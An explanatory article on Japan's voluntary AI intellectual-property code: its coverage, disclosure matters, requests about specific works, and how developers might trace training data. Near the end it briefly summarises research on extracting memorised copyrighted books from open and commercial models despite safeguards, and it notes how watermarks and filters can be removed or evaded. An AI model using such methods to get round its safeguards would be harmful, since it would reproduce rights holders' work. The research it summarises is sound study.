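Jun Okada also asked what the drafters meant by a limited circle. If the phrase only describes people who are not "the public", it should mean a small number of specified people. Yet Company C may offer its chatbot to all its customers, and the drafters set no maximum. They might instead have meant a separate exception for policy reasons. The secretariat answered his question about industry systems but not this one.

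Two days later, the trade association BSA asked the drafters to extend the example to prospective customers and similar groups. It noted that people thinking of moving to a city may use the city hall's chatbot, and that patients' relatives and visitors may use a hospital's. BSA argued that such users add no copyright risk. In the final English text, the example still covers only a service that C offers exclusively to its customers.

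This leaves it unclear whether the exclusion covers an ordinary case, in which the ferry company puts its chatbot on its home page and anyone can use it without logging in. Read strictly, the exclusion does not apply, because some visitors have never bought a ticket, so the company would be a provider. It would be exempt if it put the same chatbot behind a customer login. This difference has little to do with protecting copyright, and an FAQ could remove it.

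### Companies outside Japan

A company without a head office in Japan falls under the code if it offers its system or service to Japan. The Japanese draft adds that this includes, but is not limited to, cases where Japanese nationals can use the service. The English translation omits "but is not limited to". The drafters presumably meant people in Japan, since Japanese nationals abroad can use services that aren't aimed at Japan.

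渡邉 reads the provision as covering a wide range of services that people can use from Japan, even if the company has no Japanese subsidiary and the service has no Japanese-language interface. He names Google and OpenAI as examples of the companies it is meant for. The location of the servers does not matter, so the code asks an American developer to describe its training data even if Article 30-4 never applied to the training.

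Foreign companies can still decline, and 渡邉 notes that panel members repeatedly raised the question of fair competition with domestic companies. But 春夏冬 reports that Google was among the five companies that filed on the first day.

### Each company decides for itself

Jun Okada suggested publishing an FAQ, and the secretariat agreed to work on one. Watanabe, the chair, concluded that it should answer the questions members had raised that day. The National Diet Library's notice of the publication, on カレントアウェアネス・ポータル, mentions no FAQ, and it is unclear whether the secretariat has issued one since.

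For now, companies have to judge for themselves whether the code applies to them. On the Cabinet Office's filing form, a company gives its name, its representative, a contact person and the address of the web page with its disclosures. The form has no box for "developer" or "provider". Before adding a company to the public list, the secretariat checks only that the company is in business and has published its acceptance.

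A company that considers itself exempt does not have to file anything or give its reasons. An illustrator who doesn't find a company on the list cannot tell whether it concluded that the code didn't apply or chose to ignore it.

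## What are companies asked to publish?

Under Principle 1, a company publishes an outline of 17 matters on a public website. Eight concern the model, its training data and the people responsible for it, and nine concern the protection of intellectual property. A company can cover most of them in a line or two. It can withhold trade secrets and security information if it gives a reason.

A company normally publishes its document on its own corporate site. According to 春夏冬, a company that has trouble doing so can send the document to the Cabinet Office, which will put it online. The drafters expect companies to review the outline every year as a rule and to announce any changes.

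A company discloses the eight transparency matters themselves, such as the model's name. For the nine protective measures, it discloses what it is doing about each one, which the Cabinet Office (内閣府) draft of 18 August calls its "status of response" (対応状況). A company that discloses that it doesn't watermark its pictures therefore seems to have followed Principle 1.

The drafters left the level of detail to a separate document, which gives a sample answer for every matter. According to Cabinet Office minutes, an official told the expert panel on 18 August that these samples are also the reference form promised to companies in the code. The samples are the best evidence of what "outline" means, although companies may publish much more.

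### The model and its data

Five matters concern the model: its name and version, its history, its architecture and design, its terms of use, and how the developer trained it. The architecture entry includes the hardware and software a user needs and any licences the developer took from other companies. During the consultation on the first draft, the Japan Internet Providers Association objected that architecture and design specifications are technical intellectual property. But the secretariat's sample answer was already just "Transformer architecture", which reveals nothing useful to a competitor.

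The sample answer on training describes a model that learned to predict the next word from trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) and was then trained further on data about human preferences. This description would fit almost any chatbot on the market. In the Cabinet Office's December 2025 version, the same item also covered parameter settings, including the model's reasoning process and the grounds for its decisions, but the secretariat later dropped that part.

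The sixth matter is the data used for training, validation and similar purposes. Validation data are examples a developer holds back to check how well the model is learning. The company lists the types of data and says whether it crawled the web. It also covers private datasets from third parties, public datasets and data it collected by other means, and says whether it used synthetic data and why. In the Cabinet Office (内閣府) samples, the answer on types is "text, images, audio, video", and the answer on crawling is only "conducted" (実施).

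The sample answers on data types and sources contain no quantities. A developer that crawled nearly all its data and licensed one small archive could therefore give the same answer as one that licensed nearly everything and crawled very little. This is a serious weakness for readers who want to know how much a model depends on unlicensed work.

The data a company uses for retrieval-augmented generation are also easy to miss. The Japanese item includes the types of these data, but the sample answer beneath it has no line for them, so a company that copies the sample will leave them out. The Cabinet Office's English samples, *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, omit retrieval from the item as well. They also still include an invitation for businesses to use the examples when commenting in a consultation that closed in January 2026.

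The code asks a company to publish its crawlers' names, their purpose and the period over which they collected data, including for any crawlers that other companies ran for it. This is probably the most useful transparency entry for a website owner, who can look for the names in the site's server logs.

The last of the eight is accountability, where the company describes how far it can trace the decisions people made while developing, offering or using the system. In the sample answers, the company keeps its evaluation logs for a period set by its own rules and makes its chief AI officer responsible. The sample answers on dealing with stakeholders and on documentation only refer to an internal company rule, with no link to it, so an outsider would not learn from them what the rule contains.

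### Protecting other people's rights

The first protective measure is a written policy on intellectual property. The company makes clear who is responsible for it, reviews it at least once a year and publishes a summary. The second is not to infringe other people's rights when using data, including for training. The sample answer describes an internal process for checking this and a clause in the terms of use. The Japanese sample refers to the rights of "other companies" (他社), while the code has "others" (他者), which is pronounced the same. The sample's wording leaves out most illustrators, because they are not companies. It looks like a typing slip, but the English samples repeat it.

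Companies are also asked to try to avoid crawling pirate sites. In the sample, a company checks and excludes a site after a public body or similar source reports it, and exchanges information with rights holders' organisations. A developer that waits for reports will copy some pirated works before the reports arrive. But each report makes it harder for the developer to argue later that it didn't know the site was illegal, and under Japan's copyright guidance that knowledge can affect its liability.

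The entry on training logs is vaguer. Companies are to keep them "for a certain period", with no minimum. A footnote refers to the government's general AI guidelines for business, under which a company considers, among other things, how useful the logs would be for proving liability. In the sample answer, the company keeps logs "during the period of use", presumably while it uses the model. A company that gave this answer could retire a model after a year and delete the logs before an illustrator found her drawing on a product's packaging.

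A company should also do what it can to stop its system from producing infringing content. One kind of filter refuses prompts that name a protected character. Another compares each new picture with a database of known works and discards close matches, but it can't recognise works that aren't in the database, and a judge may disagree with it about which pictures are too similar. In the sample answer, the company says only that its system has a filter.

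Two measures concern people outside the company. First, the company tells users not to use output they think infringes someone's rights. In the sample, this notice is a clause in the terms of use, where few users will see it. Second, the company sets up a contact point for rights holders, explains as clearly as possible what a complaint must contain, and keeps a record of its responses.

### Paywalls and robots.txt

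Under the next measure in the code's Japanese text, AI companies are to use crawlers that respect other people's paywalls and instructions such as robots.txt. The Cabinet Office's English translation garbles this by listing "access restrictions via paywalls" among the things to implement, as if AI companies should put up their own paywalls.

A crawler that obeys robots.txt follows the rules addressed to its own name, or "user agent", and if there are none, the rules for all crawlers. One company may run several crawlers, such as one that collects training data, one for its search engine and one that fetches a page when a user asks about it. Blocking the training crawler does not block the others. The drafters therefore want companies to publish their practice for each user agent and give notice when it changes. 春夏冬 reports that Google publishes a list of its crawlers and offers a setting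 called Google-Extended that lets site owners refuse the use of their pages for training.

Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file would protect a work only at a particular web address, not copies that fans repost elsewhere. An illustrator whose portfolio is on a large platform usually can't edit the file at all. A developer can also truthfully say that its own crawlers obey robots.txt while buying data from a supplier whose crawler does not, so the entry on other companies' crawlers deserves as much attention as the one on the developer's own.

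A paywall is a stronger barrier if the server sends the article only to subscribers. Some sites send the full text to every browser and just cover it on the page, so a crawler can read it without logging in.

### Watermarks and C2PA

Under the remaining measure, companies are to use digital watermarks, C2PA or other methods, as far as they can, to prove where the model's output came from.

To watermark a picture, the generator makes tiny changes to the pixels, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. For text, one method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from one half. Ordinary writing would use the favoured half about 50% of the time. If 130 words out of 200 come from it, that would happen by chance less than one time in ten thousand. But 13 out of 20, the same proportion, would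 happen by chance about one time in eight, so the watermark is hard to detect in a short passage.

Cropping, heavy compression or redrawing by another model can weaken or remove an image watermark, and paraphrasing can do the same to a text watermark. A detector usually recognises only the watermark it was built for. If a developer releases a model for download, users may be able to switch off the watermarking.

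C2PA is a technical standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that supports it attaches a record to a file, with details such as which program made a picture and how someone edited it later. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content and a cryptographic signature. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches, so a viewer can detect the change.

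C2PA records are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many websites remove it from uploaded files. The signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer could have lied. A picture without a record may be a photograph, a drawing or the output of a generator that doesn't use C2PA.

C2PA records and watermarks can help a rights holder identify which generator made a suspicious picture, and so which company to ask about it. Neither shows which works the generator was trained on. They are also less useful in print. The illustrator who found her fox on a carton of iced tea could not read a C2PA record from the cardboard, and a watermark might not survive printing.

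At the August meeting, panel member Yosuke Okada, speaking from the standpoint of AI businesses, said he expected this part of Principle 1 to cause concern. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he argued that watermarking was not yet technically established and that the robots.txt demand came from the debate over the EU's AI Act, which the drafters had decided not to follow. He was right that watermarks are unreliable. His other argument is weaker, because robots.txt is some thirty years older than the AI Act and Japan's copyright guidance had already dealt with it in 2024.

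### An outline for an invented image model

Suppose a company called Asagiri offers an image generator, Kasumi 2.1. Both are invented. If Asagiri followed the samples closely, its outline might look like this:

| Matter | Asagiri's entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Kasumi 2.1 |
| History | Released 3 March 2026; fault in drawing hands fixed 9 June 2026 |
| Architecture and licences | Diffusion model. We license one component from another company and cannot name it because of a confidentiality clause. |
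| Terms of use | No unlawful use (link) |
| Training process | The model learned to remove noise from captioned pictures. We then adjusted it using people's ratings. |
| Data | Images and text. Web crawling: yes. Private datasets: under licence. Public datasets: Minato Captions. Other: from the supplier Tachibana Data. Synthetic data: yes, for safety. |
| Crawlers | KasumiBot, to improve the model, continuously since 1 April 2024. Third-party crawler: HaruBot, continuously since 10 January 2025. |
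| Accountability | Our chief AI officer is responsible. We keep evaluation logs under company rules. |
| Rights policy | Yearly review by our rights department (summary at link) |
| Avoiding infringement in data use | Internal checking process (link) |
| Paywalls and robots.txt | Our crawlers obey both (policy at link) |
| Training logs | We keep them while the model is in use |
| Pirate sites | We exclude sites after reports from public bodies |
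| Blocking infringing output | Filter installed |
| Proof of origin | C2PA and digital watermark |
| Warning to users | In our terms of use |
| Contact point | Copyright desk (link); we keep records of replies |

Suppose the illustrator posted her fox drawing in May 2025. She can now search her server logs for the names of the two crawlers, if her hosting company has kept logs from that far back. A visit by KasumiBot to the drawing's page before March 2026 would suggest that Asagiri had a copy in time to train on it, though it wouldn't prove that Asagiri trained on it. If her robots.txt file already excluded KasumiBot at the time, the visit would also contradict Asagiri's statement about its crawlers. She can also block both crawlers, write to Tachibana Data, and search Minato Captions for her drawing if the dataset is public.

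She would not learn whether either crawler visited her site, let alone whether the fox was in the training data. She couldn't work this out from the crawler dates, because KasumiBot collects continuously and the entry doesn't give the date when Asagiri stopped adding pictures to the dataset for version 2.1. A question about her page's address would fall under Principle 2. The table also leaves out how many pictures came from the web, who licensed the private datasets, which pirate sites Asagiri excluded and how often its filter fails, so a careless developer could publish almost the same table as a careful one.

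Comparing companies would also take some work, because the samples are free text and companies can arrange their pages as they like. One public comment that the Cabinet Office summarised in April 2026 asked for comparable, machine-readable entries instead. The EU has a fixed template, in which developers also name the web domains they crawled most.

### What a company may leave out

The code does not require companies to disclose "sensitive information", meaning trade secrets and information about safety or security. Nothing in the code is compulsory, but stating this makes secrecy an accepted reason for leaving something out. The secretariat put the statement in the general part and repeated it under each principle after the public consultation.

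The earlier draft stressed that trade secret concerns should not automatically justify non-disclosure. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, objected that this increased the risk of having to disclose competitively sensitive information with little bearing on copyright. BSA welcomed the new text in August. Principles 2 and 3, but not Principle 1, still contain a softer version of the draft's wording, under which companies should first give sincere consideration to a request even if it involves a trade secret.

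The Code doesn't define "trade secret". Under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act, the term covers useful business or technical information that is not publicly known and that its holder manages as a secret. A crawler's name could hardly qualify, because the crawler normally announces it to every site it visits. A list of the domains it copied might qualify, and so might the proportions in which a developer mixed its sources. The security exemption is easier to defend in some cases, since a full description of an output filter would help people get around the filter.

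Yosuke Okada asked whether a company could call disclosure technically difficult if disclosing would make it lose a competitive advantage. The secretariat replied that this was closer to a trade secret and that the company should explain it on that ground. The secretariat does not review what companies submit, so in practice they have a good deal of freedom here.

A company that leaves out part of the outline has to give its reason. The samples contain only one example of such a reason, which the Asagiri table imitates. In it, a developer has licensed a model from another company but won't name that company, because of a confidentiality clause and because the matter is central to its business. Another panel member, Okumura, asked for more examples. The secretariat said it would be hard to add any immediately but that it would work on the matter, including through a future FAQ.

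The example is also a poor one to copy. Elsewhere in the code, a company can't merely point to a contract term that restricts a principle, and must explain why the term exists. The phrase "central to our business" barely explains that. The missing name matters because a company that adapts someone else's model answers only for its own additions, and readers therefore need the name to find the outline for the original model. Under Principles 2 and 3, a provider that can't answer a question is supposed to supply the name of the model's developer, which a company following this example might refuse to reveal.

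The drafters also ask everyone to refrain from immediately criticising a company solely because it has not disclosed some of the 17 matters. They added this after the consultation, along with a call for orderly dialogue between companies, rights holders and users. The request is odd in a system that depends on public judgement, but its literal wording is narrow. It doesn't cover a company that omits nearly everything, and an illustrator can still criticise a company for giving a weak reason for not disclosing something.

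## When should a company answer a question about a particular work?

The illustrator can't learn anything about her own drawing from Asagiri's outline, so she would have to ask. Under Principle 2, a company answers someone who is taking or preparing legal action over a work and asks whether a given web address is in the training data. Under Principle 3, it answers a user who has generated something that resembles existing content online. Both answers concern web addresses, and often only whole websites, so neither person is likely to find out whether the model trained on a particular picture.

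### Who can ask under Principle 2

A person can ask under Principle 2 if she is bringing, or preparing to bring, a lawsuit, mediation or other legal proceeding to protect her own rights. The dispute must concern content such as a film, song, novel, photograph, manga or game, or a program that delivers such content. Her lawyer, or anyone else the law allows to represent her in court, can ask on her behalf. The drafters don't mention illustrators' associations, so an association would normally have to work through a member's lawyer.

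The principle also covers "legally protected interests" (法律上保護される利益), a phrase used in Article 709 of the Civil Code, the general rule on torts. It therefore seems to cover some people who have no copyright claim. An artist who believes that many imitations of her style have wronged her might sue in tort, and she could then ask the company about her website.

An illustrator often needs the answer to decide whether a lawsuit is worth its cost, but she can get it only if she is already "preparing" one. Under the Cabinet Office (内閣府) draft of 18 August, she has to give reasons that would let the company believe she is. (The English translation is garbled here and seems to expect the reasons from the AI company.) The drafters don't specify what evidence is enough. A lawyer's letter probably is, but a company could reasonably doubt an email in which she only mentions that she might sue.

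People who want the information for other reasons, such as journalists or artists who want to negotiate a licence fee without threatening legal action, can't use Principle 2. An illustrator who has never seen a suspicious output would also struggle to use it, because Article 30-4 usually makes the training lawful and she would have no grounds to sue.

The illustrator's dispute can be with someone other than the AI company. At the panel's August meeting, an official explained that the drafters also had in mind cases with a different defendant, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. In the example of the fox on the iced tea carton, her dispute is with the drinks company.

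### The illustrator's request

Suppose the drinks company's designer made the fox with a packaging app called Hakomi, another invented name, which runs on Asagiri's Kasumi 2.1. The illustrator's lawyer writes to Hakomi's maker. He explains that she is preparing to sue the drinks company and encloses the letter of complaint she has sent it. He states what she wants the answer for, and she pledges not to use it for anything else. He gives the address of the page with her drawing and encloses a photograph of the carton, to show why she suspects the model learned from that page.

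The lawyer should word the purpose carefully. If he writes "to sue the drinks company", his client can't use the answer in a later suit against Asagiri or post it online to warn other artists. "Legal claims over copies of my client's drawing" would cover the later suit but not the post. The Code doesn't specify what happens to someone who breaks the pledge.

Hakomi's maker is a provider and has never seen Kasumi's training data. A provider that can't answer is supposed to name the model's developer instead. (The Cabinet Office's English translation also gets this rule wrong by applying it when the "requesting party" is an AI business.) The lawyer then sends the same letter to Asagiri.

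If Asagiri follows the drafters' typical example, its answer covers the domain, the part of the address that identifies the website. It might reply that KasumiBot crawled the illustrator's domain and that none of the data supplied by Tachibana Data came from there. She may already have known about KasumiBot from her server logs. The information about Tachibana would be new to her, because outsiders can't normally see where a supplier got its pictures.

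### Pages, domains and works

The Code is inconsistent about how precise the answer should be. Under the principle, the question is whether the data include "URLs or other information", and a URL is normally the full address of one page. In the typical example, the creator supplies a page's full address but asks only about its domain. A company could check for the page, but one that answers only about the domain can cite the example in support.

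For an artist with her own website and fifty drawings on it, knowing whether a developer crawled the domain is fairly close to knowing whether it used a particular drawing. But a "yes" would tell her almost nothing if she posts on a platform with millions of other people's pictures, because a large crawl has very probably covered that domain. Even on a small site, a crawler can cover the domain and miss the page, and the developer can discard a picture after collecting it.

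She also cannot send the company her drawing and ask it to look for matches. At the panel's meeting, Okumura found the draft footnote on this point hard to follow and asked whether it meant that companies check for the address and not for similar content. An official confirmed that it did, and Okumura suggested making the contrast clearer. The footnote in the adopted English version adds a phrase about inquiries "beyond the scope" of the information supplied, possibly in response to his suggestion.

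A developer could therefore truthfully answer "no" about her website while holding a copy of the fox from a fan's blog. The principle does not limit her to addresses on her own site, so she can reduce this problem by searching for reposts and listing those pages too.

The drafters also limit the question to information the company can "easily access and verify". This presumably means that the company can look up the address in its own records without much trouble, which depends on how it stores its data. But a company might also read the phrase as requiring a page it can still open, so the illustrator would be wise to leave her drawing online until she has the answer.

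It is less clear whether a newspaper could ask about the documents that an AI service searches while answering. Principle 1 expressly covers data for retrieval-augmented generation, but Principles 2 and 3 do not mention retrieval. In the Japanese draft, both refer to data for training, validation "and the like" (等), and the newspaper could argue that this includes a retrieval store. The company could reply that the drafters would have named retrieval if they had meant to include it. The English version of Principle 2 omits "and the like", which would favour the company, but the Japanese text is official.

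### Fees, deadlines and lawsuits against the company itself

To prevent abuse, a company may charge a fee or limit how many requests a person can make in a given period. The drafters give no figures, but they warn against fees and limits that would discourage people from asking. A fee of 1,000 yen would hardly deter somebody who is already paying a lawyer, but a limit of one web address a year would prevent an illustrator whose drawing has spread to thirty sites from asking about most of them.

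The Code sets no fixed deadline. A company should try to answer promptly, within a reasonable period, so that the person who asked can still pursue her rights. A slow answer can harm her case if she faces a court deadline for filing evidence.

The drafters encourage each company to publish its policy on requests, taking into account technical difficulties, cost, the purpose of the request and the type of proceedings. The Japanese draft states the aim, which is to avoid an excessive burden on the company, but the English version omits it. The illustrator would at least learn from such a policy where to send a request and what to enclose.

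If the AI company would itself be the defendant, the drafters let it decide how to respond based on its litigation strategy. This is a large concession, because a lawyer for Asagiri would rarely advise it to give a claimant evidence of copying before she has filed suit.

Atsushi Okada told the panel he still doubted how fully companies would answer voluntarily once a dispute had begun or was close. The official replied that AI companies in some foreign lawsuits had disclosed information without discovery, the procedure by which parties to American lawsuits can demand evidence from each other. He named no cases. He added that the principles were meant to work outside litigation, and that the government would have to consider legislation if they proved inadequate. The first filings support Okada's doubt. 春夏冬 reports that Google and the Japanese AI company ABEJA will not answer rights holders'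 questions about individual URLs.

### A user's request under Principle 3

Suppose instead that the designer runs an image search before the carton goes to print and finds the illustrator's fox on her website. He can ask the company about it under Principle 3 without preparing any legal action, because that principle is for people who have generated content with the company's system. The drafters give almost the same case as their typical example, in which someone uses an image service and then finds an identical or similar picture on a website.

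He sends Hakomi's maker the generated fox and his prompt to show that he is a user. He gives the address of the illustrator's page, points out the resemblance and explains that he wants to decide whether to print the picture. He also pledges not to use the answer for any other purpose, or to start a lawsuit, mediation or similar procedure. Hakomi's maker then tells him whether the website's domain was among the sources of the training data. If it can't, it names Asagiri, and he asks Asagiri instead. As before, companies can set fees and limits but are warned against deterring people, and there is no fixed deadline.

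If the answer is "yes", he should probably choose another picture, because the illustrator could use the same fact to argue reliance. A "no" isn't very reassuring, since fans may have reposted her drawing elsewhere. If the two foxes are nearly identical, he shouldn't print his picture whatever the answer is. Principle 3 is therefore most useful when he thinks the resemblance is too slight to infringe but wants to know how much risk he is taking.

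Asking also carries a risk, because his letter is a record that he knew about her drawing before the carton was printed. If he goes ahead and she sues, he can hardly claim he never saw it, and she will find it easier to prove the intent or negligence she needs for damages.

The code is harder to apply if she has already sued. A "no" would help the drinks company rebut reliance, but the Japanese text of Principle 2 refers to people who file lawsuits or apply for mediation, which seems to leave out defendants. The English phrase, "currently engaged in" litigation, would include them.

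The English and Japanese versions of the Principle 3 pledge differ in a similar way. In the English version, the user promises not to use the answer in litigation at all. In the Japanese draft, he promises only not to use it to start proceedings, so he could perhaps use it in his defence if he had given that as his purpose. The secretariat ought to settle this in an FAQ, because a defendant may need the information as much as a claimant.

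### What a court can obtain

Under both principles, the drafters mention the Code of Civil Procedure's party inquiries and document production orders as other ways to get information. A production order can cover electronic records as well as paper.

| | Principle 2 request | Party inquiry (Article 163) | Document production order (Article 221) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Any generative AI business | The other party to the lawsuit | Whoever holds the document, even someone outside the lawsuit |
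| When it becomes available | While the person is preparing proceedings | Once the lawsuit has begun | Once the lawsuit has begun |
| What it can obtain | Whether an address or domain is in the data, or the developer's name | Answers about any facts needed to prepare the case | Existing records, such as crawl logs or a contract with a data supplier |
| If the recipient refuses | It should explain why; no penalty | No penalty | The court may accept the applicant's account of the document as true. Someone outside the lawsuit risks a fine of up to 200,000 yen. |

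If the illustrator sued Asagiri, Article 163 would let her ask much better questions than Principle 2 does. She could ask whether the fox itself was in the dataset, when Asagiri copied it, how many copies there were and whether the company knew that one of its sources was a pirate site. Asagiri could decline questions that are vague, ask for opinions or would take unreasonable time or money to answer. It could also decline to reveal technical or professional secrets that a witness could withhold.

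If she sued only the drinks company, she couldn't send Asagiri a party inquiry, but she could ask the drinks company which generator its designer used, what he typed and whether he uploaded a picture. She may need the generator's name before she can make a Principle 2 request, since an iced tea carton doesn't show which program drew the fox. A related rule, Article 132-2, lets a claimant who has given formal notice of the lawsuit put questions to a future defendant before filing.

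Only the production order is compulsory. With it, the illustrator could get the records themselves, whereas under Principle 2 she has to rely on the company's account of what they contain. A judge can also examine a document privately and decide whether the holder may withhold it, while the code lets a company decide for itself that something is a trade secret and decline to answer for that reason.

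A production order also has weaknesses. It covers only documents that exist, so a developer that never indexed its training data has no index to hand over. A Principle 2 request might still prompt the developer to run a search. If someone outside the lawsuit disobeys the order, the fine is trivial for a large company, and a Japanese court would find it hard to enforce an order against a developer with no presence in Japan.

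The illustrator may do best to make a request under the code before going to court. To apply for an order, she has to identify the documents she wants and explain what they would prove. If Asagiri has confirmed that KasumiBot crawled her domain, the judge has some reason to think a relevant crawl log exists. She can use Asagiri's answer to support her application only if the purpose in her original request covered that use.

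## Can a developer tell whether a given page was in its training data?

A developer can tell whether a page was in its training data if it kept the page's web address with the text or picture it took from there. Builders of public datasets often keep this record. A developer that didn't usually can't recover the address from the finished model. Even with good records, checking only the pages an author knows about can miss their work, because works often enter datasets from pages their authors have never seen.

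### From web page to training data

Commercial developers publish little about how they prepare their data, so the best-documented examples are open datasets. Many of these start from Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls a large part of the web and publishes the results every month. An example in Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* shows that its crawler stores a page's address, the time of the visit and the page's code in one record.

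The dataset's builders then extract the text and leave out menus and layout code. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how 96 Common Crawl snapshots became FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. After extraction, FineWeb's builders removed adult sites using a blocklist of addresses, then filtered pages by language and quality. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), they kept a page only if a program gave it a score of at least 0.65 for English.

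A Japanese page would normally be removed at that point. But *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers other languages, starts from the roughly 60% of documents that failed the English test, so a page missing from FineWeb can be present in FineWeb2. The published FineWeb files give the address and crawl date of each document that was kept.

Addresses are most likely to disappear when the builders remove duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this step for an open model from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. The builders first delete exact copies. They then group nearly identical documents, such as copies of an article on websites with different headers, and keep only the document with the latest crawl date from each group. If a blog reposts an essay and the crawler visits the blog last, the essay stays in the dataset under the blog's address.

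Some dataset builders also remove pages with duplicate addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes deleting pages that Common Crawl had revisited in later snapshots. This was one of the last steps, so the builders must still have had the addresses after all the filtering. They had also deleted every web address in the text, but that removed only the links within an article, not the record of where the article came from.

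The developer then mixes the web text with other material and trains on some or all of it, so a page can be in a dataset without being used to train a particular model. FineWeb's builders tested it by training models on 350 billion randomly chosen tokens, a little over 2% of the final dataset. The training program normally feeds the model only the text, so afterward only the developer's own files connect the text with its web address.

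### When someone else collected the data

A developer that buys a dataset has only the records its supplier passed on. If the supplier delivered text without web addresses, the developer has to ask for them, and the supplier may have deleted them or treat them as confidential. The developer can avoid this problem by requiring the addresses in the purchase contract.

Public datasets are often built from other datasets, so a page's web address survives only if the compilers at every stage kept it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the main training data of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, as seven kinds of material from three existing collections. One of those collections had taken its scientific papers from another dataset.

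However, anyone can search a public dataset that includes web addresses. If Minato Captions, the invented dataset in Asagiri's outline, has a column of them, the illustrator can look for her page without asking Asagiri. Several real image datasets consist mainly of links and captions, and developers download the pictures themselves. She would still need to know which version of the dataset Asagiri used and whether Asagiri removed any entries.

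### Looking up an address

To look up a page in Common Crawl, a user only has to choose a monthly crawl on its public search page and type in an address. In Common Crawl's example, a search of the October 2025 crawl for one of the foundation's help pages finds two copies, from 14 and 16 October. Each entry gives the time, the archive file, the position in that file and a checksum, a short code calculated from the content. A program can use the file name and position to fetch just that record, about 12,700 bytes, and display the archived page.

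The example also shows some of the difficulties. One copy's address begins with "www" and the other's doesn't, so a crude search could miss one. The two checksums differ, so the content was not identical on both days. Each crawl has its own index, so checking every snapshot behind FineWeb would mean running 96 searches or using Common Crawl's *URL Index*, a version better suited to bulk work. A match proves that Common Crawl copied the page, but not that any developer trained on it.

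A developer can search its own records in the same way. A program can find an entry in an alphabetical list of 3.2 billion addresses with about 32 comparisons, because each comparison halves the part of the list left to search.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Ai2 has built a tool that goes further and searches the training text itself. It takes a model's answer and finds passages that appear word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). For the largest model it covers, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

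The search is fast because Ai2 sorted the data in advance, building an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. To look for a phrase, the program goes to where the phrase would fall in that order and finds the longest match in the entries on either side. It then keeps the matches that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation.

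In a test on 98 conversations, this took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. The system ran on one rented machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of fast storage. For most documents from the main training data, users can open the text and see the address of the original page.

A model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the sentence "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace found those words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. A tool like this can therefore lead to a page the original author had nothing to do with.

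OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, so small changes to the wording defeat it. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower out of 100 than a rival method at ranking the true source. OLMoTrace searches only text, so it can't help with a picture of a fox.

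### Why a "no" proves little

Suppose nine web pages show the illustrator's fox: her own and eight reposts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage | Pages with the fox | Is her own address still there? |
|---|---|---|
| On the web | 9 | Yes |
| Copied by KasumiBot | 5 | Yes |
| After filtering | 4 | Yes |
| After removal of duplicates | 1, a fan's blog | No |
| Used in training | 1, the same blog | No |

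If Asagiri searches only its final dataset for her page's address, it will truthfully answer "no", even though the model trained on her drawing. It will answer "yes" if it also searches its crawl records, so a useful answer would state which records the company searched.

Such cases could be common. Suppose 100 artists each ask about their own page, and the developer trained on drawings by 60 of them but got the drawings of 24 of those 60 only from reposts. It would answer "yes" to 36 artists and "no" to 64, and 24 of those 64 would be wrong to conclude that it hadn't used their drawings. These figures are invented too, and nobody outside the companies knows the real proportions.

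A developer could reduce the problem by keeping the addresses of the duplicates it deletes. One open dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, lists each document's address and number of duplicates, but not the duplicates' addresses.

CODA, a Japanese association that fights piracy of films, manga and other content abroad, proposed another solution at the expert panel's hearing on 21 April 2026. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026), CODA argued that an address should be used only to identify the work, and that companies should then check whether the work itself was in the data. This is technically plausible, because developers already compare documents to remove near copies. But a developer would have to keep the data, or at least a digital fingerprint of each item, and matching pictures that people have cropped or recoloured is less reliable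 than matching addresses. The drafters did not adopt the idea.

### Testing the model from outside

Someone without access to the developer's records can test the model to infer whether a particular item was in its training data, which is called membership inference. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes the main methods.

The simplest method measures how well the model predicts a text, on the theory that it does better on text it has seen. But a nursery rhyme or a standard contract is easy to predict anyway, so some researchers compare the result with a second model's on the same text. Others give the model the beginning of a text, have it write many continuations and count how many word sequences match the real ending. The first two methods need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't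 fully reveal.

Tests for whether a text was in the training data are not very dependable for large language models. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), which proposes a method that works without access to the model's internals, gives two reasons: the training data are enormous, and texts inside and outside them overlap. For example, a newspaper article that a developer never collected may share most of its sentences with a news agency report that the developer did collect.

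Researchers also need models whose training data are public so that they can check their results, which is why *OLMo-Detect* uses OLMo 2. Even with such a model, if all the test texts it has seen are from 2023 and all the unseen ones are from 2025, a detection method may score well just by telling older texts from newer ones.

A modest error rate can make the result useless for an individual. Suppose a hypothetical test flags 60% of the pages a model trained on and 40% of those it didn't. If someone checks 10,000 pages, of which the developer used 1,000, the test correctly flags 600 and wrongly flags 3,600, so only one flag in seven is right.

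Getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word is much stronger evidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. It measured, passage by passage, how readily each model would reproduce the text. The results varied widely between models and between books, and the paper stresses that models don't memorise all their training data.

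Commercial services have safeguards against this kind of copying, but the safeguards don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

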